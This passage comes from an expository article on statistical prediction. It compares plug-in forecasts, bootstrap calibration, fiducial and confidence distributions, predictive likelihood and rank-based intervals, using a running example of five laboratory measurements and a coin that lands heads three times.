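They also reanalysed 122 years of temperature maxima from De Bilt in the Netherlands. The plug-in extreme-value model gave the 2018 heatwave a return period of 90 years in the climate of 2022. The same model gave 34 years when they averaged over the uncertain parameters, using priors chosen to make the stated probabilities match frequencies. Nobody knows the true return period, so this comparison cannot show which figure is closer to it. The simulations are better evidence that the plug-in figure is probably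 too long.

The exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, shows why rarity makes matters worse. Suppose a statistician estimates its mean from n observations and reads off the level that the next one should exceed with probability p. Averaged over samples, the true probability of exceeding that level is

$$\left(1 + \frac{\ln(1/p)}{n}\right)^{-n}.$$

When the plug-in method fits an exponential distribution to ten observations, a level that the next observation should exceed with 10 per cent probability is actually exceeded 12.6 per cent of the time. The actual rate is 2.3 per cent for a stated 1 per cent, and 0.52 per cent for a stated 0.1 per cent. The rarer the event, the larger the factor by which the method understates its probability. This happens because underestimating the mean raises the chance of exceeding the fitted level by more than an equally large overestimate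 lowers it.

### When plug-in prediction is good enough

*Maximum Likelihood and Calibrating Prior Prediction Reliability Bias Reference Charts* (Jewson, 2025) maps these errors for 18 models, with samples of 5 to 200 and stated probabilities from 1/2 down to 1/500. For one extreme-value distribution, a sample of 200 gave almost the right frequency for a 1-in-5 event. The errors became noticeable for events rarer than about 1 in 50 with 130 observations, and for events rarer than about 1 in 10 with 30 observations. With ten observations, events predicted to occur 1 time in 500 actually occurred between 1 time in 20 and 1 time in 15.

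Adding parameters also makes the error larger. With 100 observations, an event that an extreme-value model put at 1 in 200 had an actual probability of 1 in 130 when the model had three parameters and 1 in 70 when it had six. Switching to another point estimate, such as the usual unbiased estimate of a normal variance, made little difference, because the predictions still left out the uncertainty in the estimate.

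The statistician Cosma Shalizi's notebook page *Predictive Distributions in Statistics* (2026) lists accepting these errors and using the plug-in distribution anyway as one of three reasonable responses. As the sample grows, the plug-in distribution approaches the true one if the estimate approaches the true parameter and the model varies smoothly with its parameters. A Bayesian predictive distribution also approaches the true one, and Shalizi doubts whether its extra spread before then is correct in any way.

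For the normal model, the t interval answers that doubt, because its extra width brings the coverage to exactly 95 per cent and it takes no more effort to compute. The laboratory therefore has no reason to use the plug-in interval with five measurements. Shalizi's defence is more persuasive when no pivot exists, the model has few parameters and is fitted to a hundred or more observations, and the forecast is an ordinary range for one new value. The plug-in interval's coverage then falls short by about half a percentage point in the normal case, which may well be less than the error from assuming the wrong shape of curve. The defence does not apply to forecasts of rare events, of totals over a future sample as large as the past one, or of a coin that has only ever landed heads.

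## How does the bootstrap carry estimation error into a prediction?

When the sample is small and the model has no pivot, the plug-in interval is too short. The correction is often too hard to derive algebraically, so statisticians usually turn to simulation. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, measures how much an estimate varies by repeating the estimation on artificial data. The laboratory cannot repeat its five measurements thousands of times, but a computer can draw thousands of samples of five from the fitted normal curve and refit the curve to each. The refitted curves differ from one another roughly as much as curves fitted to real samples of five would.

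Statisticians use these artificial samples in two ways. The direct bootstrap uses the average of the refitted curves as the forecast. The calibration bootstrap counts how often the plug-in bound fails on the artificial data and changes the bound's nominal level to compensate. The two methods give very different intervals for the five measurements.

### Averaging the refitted models

Ian Harris proposed the direct bootstrap in 1989. The computer draws B artificial samples from the fitted model and estimates the parameters from each, giving estimates θ̂*₁, θ̂*₂ and so on. The forecast is the average of the refitted distributions:

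$$\tilde p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} p(y \mid \hat\theta^*_b).$$

Averaging the plug-in predictive distributions from many bootstrap samples approximates an integral of the same form as the Bayesian predictive distribution, with the bootstrap distribution of the estimate in place of the posterior. The averaging is meant to add the spread from estimation error that plug-in prediction leaves out.

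Harris judged forecasts by their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. If q is the true density of the next observation and p̂ is the forecast, the divergence is

$$D(q, \hat p) = \int q(y)\,\log\frac{q(y)}{\hat p(y)}\,dy .$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the extra log loss a forecaster should expect from using p̂ instead of the true density, and it is zero only if the two agree. Because p̂ changes from sample to sample, statisticians average the divergence over samples. Tian and colleagues report Harris's result that, in large samples, the direct bootstrap has a smaller average divergence than the plug-in method for natural exponential families, which include the binomial, the Poisson and the normal with a known standard deviation.

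For example, if the laboratory knows that σ is 1, the plug-in forecast is a normal curve with variance 1 around the sample average. Its average divergence is 1/(2n), or 0.100 for five measurements. The direct bootstrap gives a normal curve with variance 1 + 1/n, which lowers the divergence to ½ ln(1 + 1/n), or 0.091. It also gives the right coverage, because the central 95 per cent of the wider curve is the exact prediction interval for a known σ.

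Most of this benefit to coverage disappears when the laboratory has to estimate σ too. The centres of the refitted curves vary around 10.1 with variance σ̂²/5, which adds spread to the forecast. But the maximum-likelihood estimate of a variance from five values averages four fifths of the true variance, so the refitted curves are too narrow, with an average variance of 4σ̂²/5. The two variances add up to σ̂², which is also the variance of the plug-in curve. The averaged curve has slightly heavier tails, so its 95 per cent interval is 8.70 to 11.50, compared with 8.74 to 11.46 for the plug-in curve. Its coverage is 82.5 per cent, one percentage point higher than the plug-in interval's.

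The direct bootstrap does not change the forecast for a single coin flip. After two heads in three flips, the estimate of θ is 2/3, and the estimates from artificial samples also average 2/3, so the forecast probability of heads on the next flip is still 2/3.

Tian and colleagues prove that the coverage error of the direct bootstrap is generally of order 1/n, the same order as for the plug-in method. This is consistent with Harris's result, because divergence measures the fit of the whole predictive distribution, and a forecast can reduce it without having accurate 95 per cent limits.

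### Resetting the level

In 1990 Rudolf Beran proposed measuring the failure rate instead. His procedure, as Tian and colleagues describe it, takes six steps to find an upper bound that the next observation will stay below with probability 1 − α.

1. Draw an artificial sample, of the same size as the real one, from the model fitted to the real data.
2. Estimate the parameters again from the artificial sample.
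3. Draw an artificial future value y* from the model fitted to the real data.
4. Work out u*, the probability that the refitted model from step 2 gives to values no larger than y*.
5. Repeat these steps many times, and find the number that a share 1 − α of the u* values fall below.
6. Use that number, in place of 1 − α, as the level at which to read the bound off the original fitted model.

The statistician knows the true parameters of the artificial world because they are the estimates from the real data. Step 4 tests forecasts made from the artificial sample alone. If plug-in forecasts were perfect, the u* values would spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 97.5 per cent of them would fall below 0.975. With five measurements, too many are close to 0 or 1, so the number found in step 5 is larger than 0.975.

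The 97.5 per cent point of the u* values is 0.99966. The original fitted curve reaches that level at 10.1 + 3.40 × 0.693 = 12.46, which is the laboratory's upper limit. By symmetry, the lower limit is 7.74. These are the limits of the exact t interval. A computer simulation reproduces them with some random error, and with 5,000 repetitions each limit has a standard error of about 0.07.

| Method | Interval for the sixth measurement | True coverage |
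|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 8.74 to 11.46 | 81.5% |
| Direct bootstrap | 8.70 to 11.50 | 82.5% |
| Calibration bootstrap | 7.74 to 12.46 | 95% |

The agreement is exact because u* depends only on a pivot, which is the distance from the future value to the estimated mean divided by the estimated standard deviation. This pivot has the same distribution in the bootstrap simulation as in reality. Tian and colleagues prove that calibration is exact for every location-scale family, provided the data are complete or the test stopped after a fixed number of failures.

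When an exponential distribution is fitted to ten observations, the next observation exceeds the plug-in 1-in-100 level 2.3 per cent of the time. Calibration replaces this level with the fitted curve's 1-in-347 level, which the next observation exceeds exactly 1 per cent of the time.

Calibration is only approximate for most models, because they have no pivot. Beran proved that under regularity conditions its coverage error is of order 1/n², so doubling a large sample cuts the error to about a quarter. The plug-in method's coverage falls short by about c(θ)/n, and the simulation in effect estimates this shortfall as c(θ̂)/n. In any one sample θ̂ may be some way from θ, but these errors largely cancel over many samples, leaving an average difference between c(θ̂) and c(θ) of order 1/n. Dividing that by n gives 1/n². Unlike the algebraic correction, calibration needs no formula for c, because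 the computer finds the shortfall by counting.

Hall, Peng and Tajvidi, in *On prediction intervals based on predictive likelihood or bootstrap methods*, compared calibration with predictive likelihood, a family of methods that remove the parameters from the joint likelihood of the past and future data. Without calibration, predictive likelihood had a coverage error of order 1/n, and the plug-in method was better in some important practical cases. Calibration reduced the coverage error of both methods by one order in 1/n, so they recommended calibrating the plug-in method, which is simpler.

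According to Beran (1992), in *Controlling Conditional Coverage Probability in Prediction*, such corrections can make the error in overall coverage shrink as fast as any chosen power of 1/n in sufficiently regular models. But coverage for the particular sample in hand usually approaches the stated level no faster than 1/√n, because it depends on how far that sample's estimate is from the true parameter value.

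### Reversing the errors

Calibration is equivalent to a corrected form of averaging, which also explains why the direct bootstrap helps the laboratory so little. In the artificial world, the true mean is 10.1 and the true standard deviation is 0.69. Suppose one artificial sample has mean 10.4 and standard deviation 0.50. Its mean is too high by 0.6 of its own standard deviation, and its standard deviation is only 72 per cent of the true one. The direct bootstrap still treats a normal curve with the sample's mean and standard deviation as a candidate for the truth.

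If the laboratory's real sample erred in the same way, the true mean would be 0.6 × 0.69 below 10.1, or about 9.68, and the true standard deviation would be 0.69/0.72, or 0.96. Averaging curves corrected in this way, instead of the refitted curves, gives the t interval. Tian and colleagues call this the GPQ-bootstrap, after "generalised pivotal quantity", and show that for location-scale families it gives the same predictive distribution as calibration. The direct bootstrap fails here because it repeats estimation errors instead of reversing them, so a sample that underestimates σ leads to artificial samples that, on average, underestimate it again.

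### A test on the gamma distribution

To compare the methods without a pivot, Tian and colleagues ran a simulation with the gamma distribution. They used ten sample sizes, from 5 to 50 in steps of five, and shape parameters of 0.5, 2 and 3. For each of the thirty combinations they drew 5,000 samples, and for each sample they computed the bounds from 5,000 bootstrap draws. Since they knew the true distribution, they calculated the exact probability that a new value would fall on the correct side of each bound, and they averaged these probabilities over the samples.

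The calibration bootstrap had the best coverage, close to the stated level even with five observations. The direct bootstrap had poor coverage and did not improve on the plug-in method. Two fiducial methods also did well, but not as well as calibration in small samples. Tian and colleagues say the simulation was small, but a second one gave similar results with the inverse Gaussian distribution, another skewed model for positive quantities.

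They also simulated life tests on components with Weibull lifetimes, in which only 5, 10 or 20 per cent fail before the test ends and the expected number of failures ranges from 5 to 100. Calibration almost always had the best coverage. The direct bootstrap improved on the plug-in method for upper bounds when the test stopped at a fixed time, but the two did about equally well when it stopped at a fixed number of failures. Tian and colleagues therefore advise against the direct bootstrap for continuous models outside the location-scale families, since it takes far more computing than the plug-in method and brings no gain.

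### Where averaging works better

That advice doesn't apply to forecasts of totals that grow with the data, such as the number of failures among thousands of units in service. For those forecasts, the plug-in method's main fault is that it leaves out some of the spread, and adding it corrects the problem.

If a coin has landed heads 60 times in 100 flips, the plug-in 95 per cent interval for the number of heads in the next 100 flips extends about 9.6 either side of 60. The variation in the refitted values of θ doubles the variance of the forecast, so the direct bootstrap interval extends about 13.5 either side. When the observed and future samples are large and equal in size, the wider interval raises the coverage from about 83 per cent to the intended 95.

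*Predicting the Number of Future Events* compares the methods by simulation on the engineering version of this problem. The direct and GPQ bootstraps generally had better coverage than calibration, although all three are asymptotically correct. When only a small fraction of the units had failed, the calibrated lower bounds were too conservative and the upper bounds were not conservative enough. Calibration was better for only a few of the upper bounds.

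### Resampling the data

In all the methods so far, the computer draws artificial samples from the fitted model. Tadayoshi Fushiki, Fumiyasu Komaki and Kazuyuki Aihara studied a nonparametric version that draws them from the data with replacement. One artificial sample for the laboratory might be 9.1, 9.1, 10.0, 10.4 and 11.2. The statistician fits the normal model to each sample and averages the fitted curves as before. This applies bagging, a machine-learning technique that averages predictions over resampled data sets, to the plug-in forecast. Only the resampling is nonparametric, so the forecast still depends on a parametric model.

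Drawing from the data can be an advantage when the model is wrong. Fushiki (2005), in *Bootstrap prediction and Bayesian prediction under misspecified models*, compared this method with Bayesian prediction by their average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. For a model with one parameter, the Bayesian forecast's average divergence is larger by about

$$\frac{(\lambda - 1)^2}{2n},$$

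where λ is the actual variance of the estimate in large samples divided by the variance that the model implies. If the model is right, λ is 1 and the difference vanishes at this order. Otherwise the bootstrap is better, because resampled data sets show how much the estimate really varies. A posterior takes its width from the assumed model, whether or not that model is correct.

Suppose a laboratory assumes that σ is 1 and estimates only the mean, when σ is really 1.5. Then λ is 2.25 and the bootstrap's advantage is about 0.78/n, or 0.016 with fifty measurements. Assuming the wrong σ adds 0.22 to the loss even if the laboratory knows the mean exactly, so the bootstrap recovers only a small part of the loss. Estimating σ as well would help far more. Fushiki argues more generally that the difference between the methods is unimportant when the model is badly wrong, and that people in practice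 would look for a better model. He recommends the bootstrap when the model is moderately wrong and the forecaster has no strong prior information. His numerical experiments used low-dimensional models, and he had not confirmed the advantage on real problems.

Five measurements are uncomfortably few for this kind of resampling. One artificial sample in 625 consists of the same measurement five times, and the normal curve fitted to it has zero width. The averaged forecast therefore has small spikes of probability at the five observed values.

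### Forecasting a time series

Resampling a time series one observation at a time destroys the connection between each value and the one before it. Statisticians therefore usually fit a model of that connection, compute the residuals (the part of each value that the model does not explain) and resample those. They can also resample whole blocks of consecutive values. *Bootstrap prediction intervals for linear, nonlinear, and nonparametric autoregressions* (Pan and Politis, 2016) develops the residual approach for models that predict each value from the few before it.

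The simplest such model is $X_t = \rho X_{t-1} + e_t$, where ρ is a fixed fraction and $e_t$ is fresh noise. A forecast of tomorrow's value starts from today's known value, so the artificial forecasts should too. There are two ways to do this.

- The forward scheme generates an artificial series from past to future and re-estimates ρ from it. It then puts the real last value back, and compares an artificial next value, generated with the original estimate of ρ, with the forecast from the re-estimated one.
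- The backward scheme starts from the real last value and generates the series back into the past, so every artificial series ends where the real one does.

In either scheme, the spread of the differences between artificial values and artificial forecasts gives the width of the interval. This spread includes the new noise and the error in estimating ρ. The backward scheme follows the conditions of the real forecast more closely, but it needs a model that runs backwards in time. For a linear series, the backward errors are uncorrelated but generally not independent unless the noise is normal, so they are harder to resample correctly.

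Residuals tend to be smaller than true forecast errors because the model has already adjusted to each observation. Pan and Politis therefore also use predictive residuals, which compare each observation with the prediction of a model refitted without it. The laboratory's 11.2, for example, has a residual of 1.1 from the average of all five measurements but a predictive residual of 1.375 from the average of the other four.

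In *Bootstrap Calibrated Predictive Distributions for Time Series*, Fonseca, Giummolè and Vidoni extend Beran's calibration method to time series and obtain intervals whose coverage is equal or close to the target. According to Tian and colleagues, most of the formal theory for dependent data concerns normally distributed processes, and the non-normal case needs more work.

### What the bootstrap needs in place of a prior

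The calibration bootstrap never puts a probability distribution on the parameter, so it needs no prior. It measures how often a rule fails when the parameter equals the estimate, and it works if the rule would fail about as often at the true parameter. The two failure rates are equal if there is a pivot. Otherwise, the method relies on the estimate being close to the true value and on the failure rate changing slowly between them. The statistician can partly check this by repeating the simulation at other plausible parameter values and seeing whether the failure rate changes much.

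The direct bootstrap is closer to Bayesian practice because it averages over parameter values. Kuboki (1993), in *Inferential Distributions for Non-Bayesian Predictive Fit*, derived another set of weights for this averaging by asking which estimates a second, imagined sample might produce, given the first. For exponential families, as the imagined sample grows, the weights approach the posterior that comes from Jeffreys' prior, a standard prior computed from the model alone. Kuboki regards this as a non-Bayesian justification for using that prior, but a Bayesian could equally say that the calculation already included a prior. Muliere and Secchi, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Predictive Inference and Bootstrap Techniques*, ask a similar question about resampling the data.

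Without a prior, the bootstrap depends heavily on the fitted model or the sample, so faults in either affect its predictions. If the computer draws artificial future values from the laboratory's five measurements, none can exceed 11.2, although for any continuous distribution a sixth measurement has a one in six chance of exceeding the largest of five. Simulating values beyond the data requires a parametric model, and calibration cannot show whether that model is right, because it tests the forecasting rule only on data that the same model generated. If a normal curve were fitted to exponential measurements, the simulation would put 2.5 per cent of new values above the upper limit, when the actual figure is 5.2 per cent.

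Both forms of the bootstrap fail on the three heads, as the plug-in method did. Every artificial sample is three heads, so the direct bootstrap also gives tails a probability of zero. The calibration bootstrap leaves the plug-in forecast unchanged because that forecast never fails in the simulations.

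## Can a frequentist give a full probability distribution for the next observation?

Suppose the laboratory's instrument cannot read above 12, and we want to know how likely the sixth measurement is to go off the scale. The prediction interval from 7.74 to 12.46 includes 12 but does not give that probability. However, the laboratory can compute a bound at any level, and the bounds at all levels together make up a probability distribution.

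### From bounds to a distribution

For the five measurements, the upper prediction bound at any level is 10.1 + 0.849t, where t is the quantile at that level of Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom.

| Level | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 97.5% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 10.10 | 10.73 | 11.40 | 11.91 | 12.46 | 13.28 |

Each level can be read as the probability that the next measurement falls at or below its bound. The bound for level 95.6 per cent is 12, so the sixth measurement has a 4.4 per cent chance of exceeding 12. The plug-in distribution, a normal curve with mean 10.1 and standard deviation 0.69, gives 0.3 per cent. The chance of exceeding 13 is 1.3 per cent from the bounds and about 1 in 70,000 from the plug-in distribution.

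Tian and colleagues point out that any method of computing bounds yields a distribution in this way. When there is a pivot, no table of bounds is necessary. Lawless and Fredette (2005), in *Frequentist prediction intervals and predictive distributions*, define a frequentist predictive distribution as a confidence distribution for the future value, and they give a formula for it. Let q(x, y) be a pivot that increases with the future value y, and let Q be the pivot's cumulative distribution function. The predictive distribution is then

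$$F_p(y; x) = Q\big(q(x, y)\big).$$

For the laboratory, q is T = (y − 10.1)/0.849 and Q is the distribution function of Student's t, so the result is a t distribution centred on 10.1. The absolute value of T, which gave the two-sided interval, would not work here because it falls and then rises as y increases.

The predictive distribution need not have the same shape as the model. Barndorff-Nielsen and Cox, in *Prediction and asymptotics*, show this for the exponential distribution, where the next waiting time divided by the average of the past ones is a pivot. With n past waiting times averaging x̄, the chance that the next one exceeds y is

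$$\left(1 + \frac{y}{n\bar x}\right)^{-n}.$$

If ten waiting times average ten minutes, the predictive curve gives a wait of more than an hour a probability of 1 in 110, while the fitted exponential curve gives 1 in 403. The predictive curve has a heavier tail because the true mean may well be longer than ten minutes.

For models without a pivot, Lawless and Fredette's approach amounts to applying the calibration bootstrap at every level at once. For the five measurements, it lowers the plug-in probability of a value below 12 from 99.7 per cent to 95.6 per cent. Tian and colleagues warn that one simulation formula for this fails far into the upper tail, where the plug-in level is so close to one that the computer doesn't have enough decimal places to represent it accurately.

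### What the 4.4 per cent means

The value 12 is 2.45 sample standard deviations above the laboratory's average. Suppose many laboratories each take five measurements from a normal population, set a bound 2.45 sample standard deviations above their own average, and then measure once more. The sixth measurement will exceed the bound in 4.4 per cent of cases, whatever the populations' means and standard deviations. The plug-in method gives this event a probability of 0.3 per cent, which is too low by a factor of about fifteen.

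The same holds at every level. If we draw a sample $X$ and a future value $Y$ and compute $F_p(Y; X)$, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The predictive distribution is calibrated in this sense.

The predictive probability of a reading above 12 is still not the conditional probability given the five measurements. As with the coin's flips, past results do not change the chance of the next one, which here depends only on μ and σ. The chance of a reading above 12 is 0.7 per cent if μ is 10.1 and σ is 0.775, and 6.7 per cent if μ is 10.5 and σ is 1. Lawless and Fredette, whom Tian and colleagues quote, call predictive distributions conditional only "in a loose sense", and say that people generally study them as estimators of the true distribution. Tian and colleagues write $F_p(y; x)$ with a semicolon instead of the usual vertical bar to distinguish it from a conditional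 distribution.

The distinction matters in practice because the calibration applies to bounds that move with the sample, and 12 is a fixed number. Suppose σ is known to be 1, so that the predictive distribution is normal with the sample average as its mean and variance 1.2. If μ is really 10, a reading above 12 has a 2.3 per cent chance. Averaged over samples of five, the predictive distribution gives it 4.5 per cent, about twice the true figure. (The plug-in distribution averages 3.4 per cent, so on this measure it does better.)

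A weaker guarantee does hold for the fixed threshold of 12. If the predictive distribution assigns a probability of at most 5 per cent to a reading above 12, then the 95 per cent bound is at or below 12, so any reading above 12 also exceeds the bound. The chance that the method assigns 5 per cent or less and the reading then exceeds 12 is therefore at most 5 per cent.

Cella and Martin (2022), in *Valid inferential models for prediction in supervised learning problems*, require this guarantee for every possible event, and ordinary probability distributions do not meet that condition. For example, with μ = 10 and σ = 1 again, the next reading has a 95.4 per cent chance of lying between 8 and 12. The predictive distribution is wider than the true one, so it gives this event a probability of at most 93.2 per cent, whatever the sample. The error is small here, but Cella and Martin show that if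 the only assumption is that the order of the observations does not matter, no single probability distribution can meet their condition for all events. They recommend giving a lower and an upper probability instead.

Another way out is to stop reading the numbers as probabilities. Martin and Lingham (2014), in *Prior-free probabilistic prediction of future observations*, convert the predictive distribution into a plausibility for each candidate value, which for two-sided prediction is

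$$1 - |2F_p(y; x) - 1|.$$

This plausibility equals 1 at the median and falls towards 0 in both tails. For a reading of 12 it is 0.089, because 12 lies on the edge of the central 91.1 per cent interval. Xie and Zheng (2020), in *Homeostasis phenomenon in predictive inference when using a wrong learning model*, derive the same curve by stacking the prediction intervals of all levels, and they interpret its height at y as a p-value for the hypothesis that the next observation equals y. The values with plausibility above 5 per cent make up the 95 per cent interval, which has exact coverage at every sample size when there is a pivot. Plausibilities are less convenient than probabilities for someone weighing the cost of an off-scale reading, because they cannot be added together or used to compute an expected cost.

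### Comparing distributions by log loss

More than one forecast distribution can be perfectly calibrated. If σ is known to be 1, the laboratory could ignore its last four measurements and forecast from the first alone, using a normal curve with mean 9.1 and variance 2. This forecast is perfectly calibrated over repeated samples, and it puts the probability of a reading above 12 at 2.0 per cent. The forecast from all five measurements is also perfectly calibrated, but it puts that probability at 4.1 per cent. The second forecast is obviously preferable, but calibration alone cannot show this.

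Expected log loss does capture it, because it rewards a forecast for putting high density where the observation lands. Consider any forecast that is a normal curve centred on the average of n measurements, with variance 1 + v. Its average extra log loss, compared with a forecaster who knows μ, is

$$\frac12\left[\ln(1+v) + \frac{1 + 1/n}{1+v} - 1\right].$$

The first term is the loss from spreading the forecast more widely. The second is the loss from missing, and it shrinks as the curve widens. Its numerator is the variance of the forecast error, found earlier from the pivot. Setting v = 0 gives the plug-in loss of 1/(2n). For curves of this kind, the total is smallest when v = 1/n, where the last two terms cancel and leave ½ ln(1 + 1/n). The direct bootstrap and the pivot both give this curve. Its loss is below 1/(2n) because ln(1 + u) is less than u for every positive u.

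The comparison goes back to John Aitchison's *Goodness of Prediction Fit* (1975). As Kuboki describes the result, the plug-in forecast often has a higher expected loss than a Bayesian forecast with a vague prior, whatever the value of the parameter. This should interest a frequentist because the Bayesian forecast's advantage does not depend on averaging over a prior. For the normal model, the pivot gives Aitchison's better forecast without using a prior.

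The gain is tiny when σ is known but much larger when the laboratory must also estimate σ. The same kind of calculation for the t curve gives the figures below.

| Extra log loss | Plug-in, σ known | Pivot, σ known | Plug-in, σ estimated | Pivot, σ estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 measurements | 0.100 | 0.091 | 0.753 | 0.219 |
| 20 measurements | 0.025 | 0.024 | 0.065 | 0.051 |

A loss of 0.753 means the true curve typically gives the next measurement about 2.1 times the density that the plug-in curve does. The factor is about 1.24 for the t curve. The plug-in method does badly because a sample of five sometimes has a very small standard deviation, and the fitted curve then gives almost no density to ordinary readings.

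Lawless and Fredette prove more generally that their predictive distributions have a lower average divergence than the plug-in distribution under certain conditions, and are optimal in some models with the right symmetry, such as symmetry under a shift of origin or a change of units. Fredette's University of Waterloo thesis, *Prediction of recurrent events*, develops the approach for repeated events and applies it to car warranty claims. Kuboki studied a family of forecasts for gamma distributions whose shape is known. In the exponential case, the best of these is the forecast given by the pivot.

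### Averaging over a fiducial distribution

Few models have a pivot, so statisticians have looked for other ways to get a full predictive distribution. The direct bootstrap replaces the posterior in the Bayesian formula with the distribution of refitted estimates. Wang, Hannig and Iyer (2012), in *Fiducial prediction intervals*, use Fisher's fiducial distribution instead.

The fiducial method begins with an equation for how the data arise. If σ is 1, a measurement X equals μ + E, where E is a standard normal error, so μ = X − E. Once the laboratory has observed X = x, the error is fixed but unknown, and the fiducial step is to keep treating it as a standard normal draw. This gives μ a normal distribution centred on x with variance 1. A frequentist may well object that μ is a fixed number and that rearranging the equation does not make it random.

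Two measurements give two equations that must agree on μ, so the errors must satisfy E₁ − E₂ = x₁ − x₂. This condition gives μ a normal distribution around the average of the two measurements, with variance 1/2. To predict the average of three more measurements, Wang and colleagues add the variance of that average, 1/3. The resulting interval is the average of the first two measurements plus or minus 1.96√(5/6), the same interval the pivot gives.

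The two approaches also agree when σ is unknown. The fiducial recipe is to draw a value for σ and then one for μ, add a new normal error to μ, and repeat. For the laboratory's data, the resulting values follow the t curve centred on 10.1, so 4.4 per cent of them exceed 12. Wang and colleagues also used the recipe to find limits that at least p of m future observations will exceed, and their factors matched those Fertig and Mann had tabulated in 1977 by other means.

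The fiducial recipe also works where no exact pivot exists. In a test of 1,000 integrated circuits, 20 failed to conform, and the task is to bound the number of bad circuits in the next 1,000. The fiducial 95 per cent upper bound is 31, against 32 from the hypergeometric method and 28 from the plug-in method. In general, Wang and colleagues prove only that the coverage approaches the stated level as the sample grows, and they rely on examples to support the method for small samples. For a single new observation, the plug-in method's coverage also approaches the stated level as the sample grows.

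For the coin, the forecast also depends on a choice that the data do not determine. Each flip can be written as an equation in which a computer draws a number U between 0 and 1 and the result is heads if U is at most θ. Three heads then mean that θ lies somewhere between the largest of the three draws and 1. Wang and colleagues pick a point at random in that range. The largest of three draws averages 3/4, so the random point averages 7/8, and the forecast probability of heads on the fourth flip is 87.5 per cent. Always choosing the bottom of the range would give 75 per cent, and always choosing the top would give 100 per cent. In *Fiducial Prediction and Semi-Bayesian Inference*, Dawid and Wang raise the more general worry that fiducial logic applied to prediction has some consequences that seem unacceptable unless the model meets strong extra conditions. Whether one can update a fiducial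 distribution as new data arrive is a separate problem.

### Averaging over a confidence distribution

A confidence distribution looks like a probability distribution for a parameter, but it only summarises confidence intervals, so the parameter need not be random. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method* (2025) gives the standard definition, from Schweder and Hjort. A confidence distribution is a function C(x, θ) that is a cumulative distribution function in θ for any fixed data x and, at the true parameter value, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 over repeated samples. Because of this uniformity, its quantiles are the end points of confidence intervals.

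In *Prediction with confidence*, Shen, Liu and Xie (2018) replace the posterior with a confidence distribution. For a normal mean with σ = 1, the confidence distribution is normal around the sample average with variance 1/n. Averaging the model over it gives the familiar normal curve with variance 1 + 1/n. For the exponential distribution, the method gives the same formula as the pivot. Shen's thesis behind this work, *Advances in confidence distribution* (2017), also gives a simulation algorithm and uses the method to forecast how many applications a government agency will receive.

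The theory covers fewer cases than these examples suggest. According to Tian and colleagues, Shen and colleagues proved that the intervals are asymptotically correct for models with a single parameter. How to define a confidence distribution for several parameters at once remains an open question. The proof doesn't cover the laboratory's normal model, where μ and σ are both unknown.

Even exact coverage does not determine a unique predictive distribution. For location-scale families other than the normal, Tian and colleagues describe two predictive distributions that generally differ slightly, although the bounds from both have exactly the stated coverage. One comes from the calibration bootstrap, and the other from a fiducial distribution that accounts for the pattern of gaps between observations in the particular sample.

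### Predictive likelihood

Predictive likelihood removes the parameter from the joint likelihood without needing a distribution over it. Rescaling the result to sum to one over the candidate future values gives a predictive distribution. Hinkley (1979) proposed one definition in *Predictive Likelihood*, hoping to reduce the non-uniqueness of frequentist predictions. By 1990 there were enough rival definitions that Bjornstad (1990) reviewed and compared them in *Predictive Likelihood*.

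The simplest version removes the parameters by maximising over them. For each candidate sixth value, the laboratory finds the μ and σ that best fit all six numbers and records the likelihood at that fit. After rescaling, these likelihoods form a t curve with five degrees of freedom, centred on 10.1. Under this curve, a reading above 12 has a probability of 2.7 per cent, between the plug-in figure of 0.3 per cent and the calibrated 4.4 per cent. The 95 per cent interval runs from 8.15 to 12.05 and has a true coverage of 91.7 per cent, compared with 81.5 per cent for the plug-in interval.

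That is a substantial improvement, but the error still shrinks at the same rate. In large samples the shortfall is about 11/n percentage points for this method and 51/n for the plug-in method. Hall and colleagues found this order of error for predictive likelihood in general. They attribute it partly to how these methods approximate the unknown density, without correcting for its curvature as the parameter changes. Tian and colleagues cite them for the broader point that many predictive distributions do not reduce the order of the coverage error.

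For the coin, the maximum likelihood over θ is 1 if the fourth flip is heads (θ⁴) and 27/256 if it is tails (θ³(1 − θ)). Rescaling these values to sum to 1 gives heads a probability of 90.5 per cent. Hinkley's definition instead removes θ by conditioning on the total number of heads, as Thatcher's method did. The likelihoods are then 1 for heads and 1/4 for tails, so heads has a probability of 80 per cent, as under Laplace's rule.

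| Forecast after three heads in three flips | Probability of heads |
|---|---|
| Plug-in | 100% |
| Predictive likelihood, by maximising | 90.5% |
| Fiducial, with a random choice of solution | 87.5% |
| Predictive likelihood, by conditioning | 80% |

None of these four forecasts required a specified prior, and repeated sampling gives no basis for choosing between them. Among all the runs in which a given coin starts with three heads, the fourth flip lands heads with frequency θ, which may be 0.5 for one coin and 0.95 for another, so no single number can match that frequency for every coin. The normal model avoids this problem because it has a pivot, but the coin model has none, so each method relies on its own convention. *Nonparametric Predictive Distributions Based on Conformal Prediction* (Vovk, Shen and colleagues, 2019) instead builds predictive distributions that stay valid when the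 parametric model is wrong.

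## Can prediction do without a parametric model as well?

Nearly all the forecasts so far of the laboratory's sixth measurement have assumed a normal curve. If the curve has the wrong shape, the stated coverage may be wrong, and more data do not fix it. Statisticians can avoid choosing a curve by working with ranks, the positions of the observations when sorted by size.

### Ranks

Suppose a laboratory has 19 measurements and will take one more. If the joint probability of the 20 numbers does not depend on their order, each is equally likely to be the largest. The last therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding all the others, so the largest of the first 19 is an upper bound for it with exactly 95 per cent coverage. This holds for any continuous distribution, because continuous measurements have no ties.

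Observations are exchangeable if their joint probability does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from an urn. Flips of a coin picked at random from a box of differently biased coins are also exchangeable, although they are not independent, because early heads suggest a coin that favours heads. If observations are exchangeable, the rank of the last one is a pivot, because every rank is equally likely whatever the distribution.

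Tian and colleagues give the general rule that the range from the r-th smallest to the s-th smallest of n past values contains the next value with probability (s − r)/(n + 1). For the five measurements, the range from 9.1 to 11.2 has coverage 4/6, or 66.7 per cent. The t interval at the same level runs from 9.17 to 11.03, so dropping the assumption of normality widens the laboratory's interval only slightly at this level.

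Prediction without a parametric model loses much more at high coverage levels. The five measurements cannot give a 95 per cent interval, because the chance that the next value falls outside their range is one in three.

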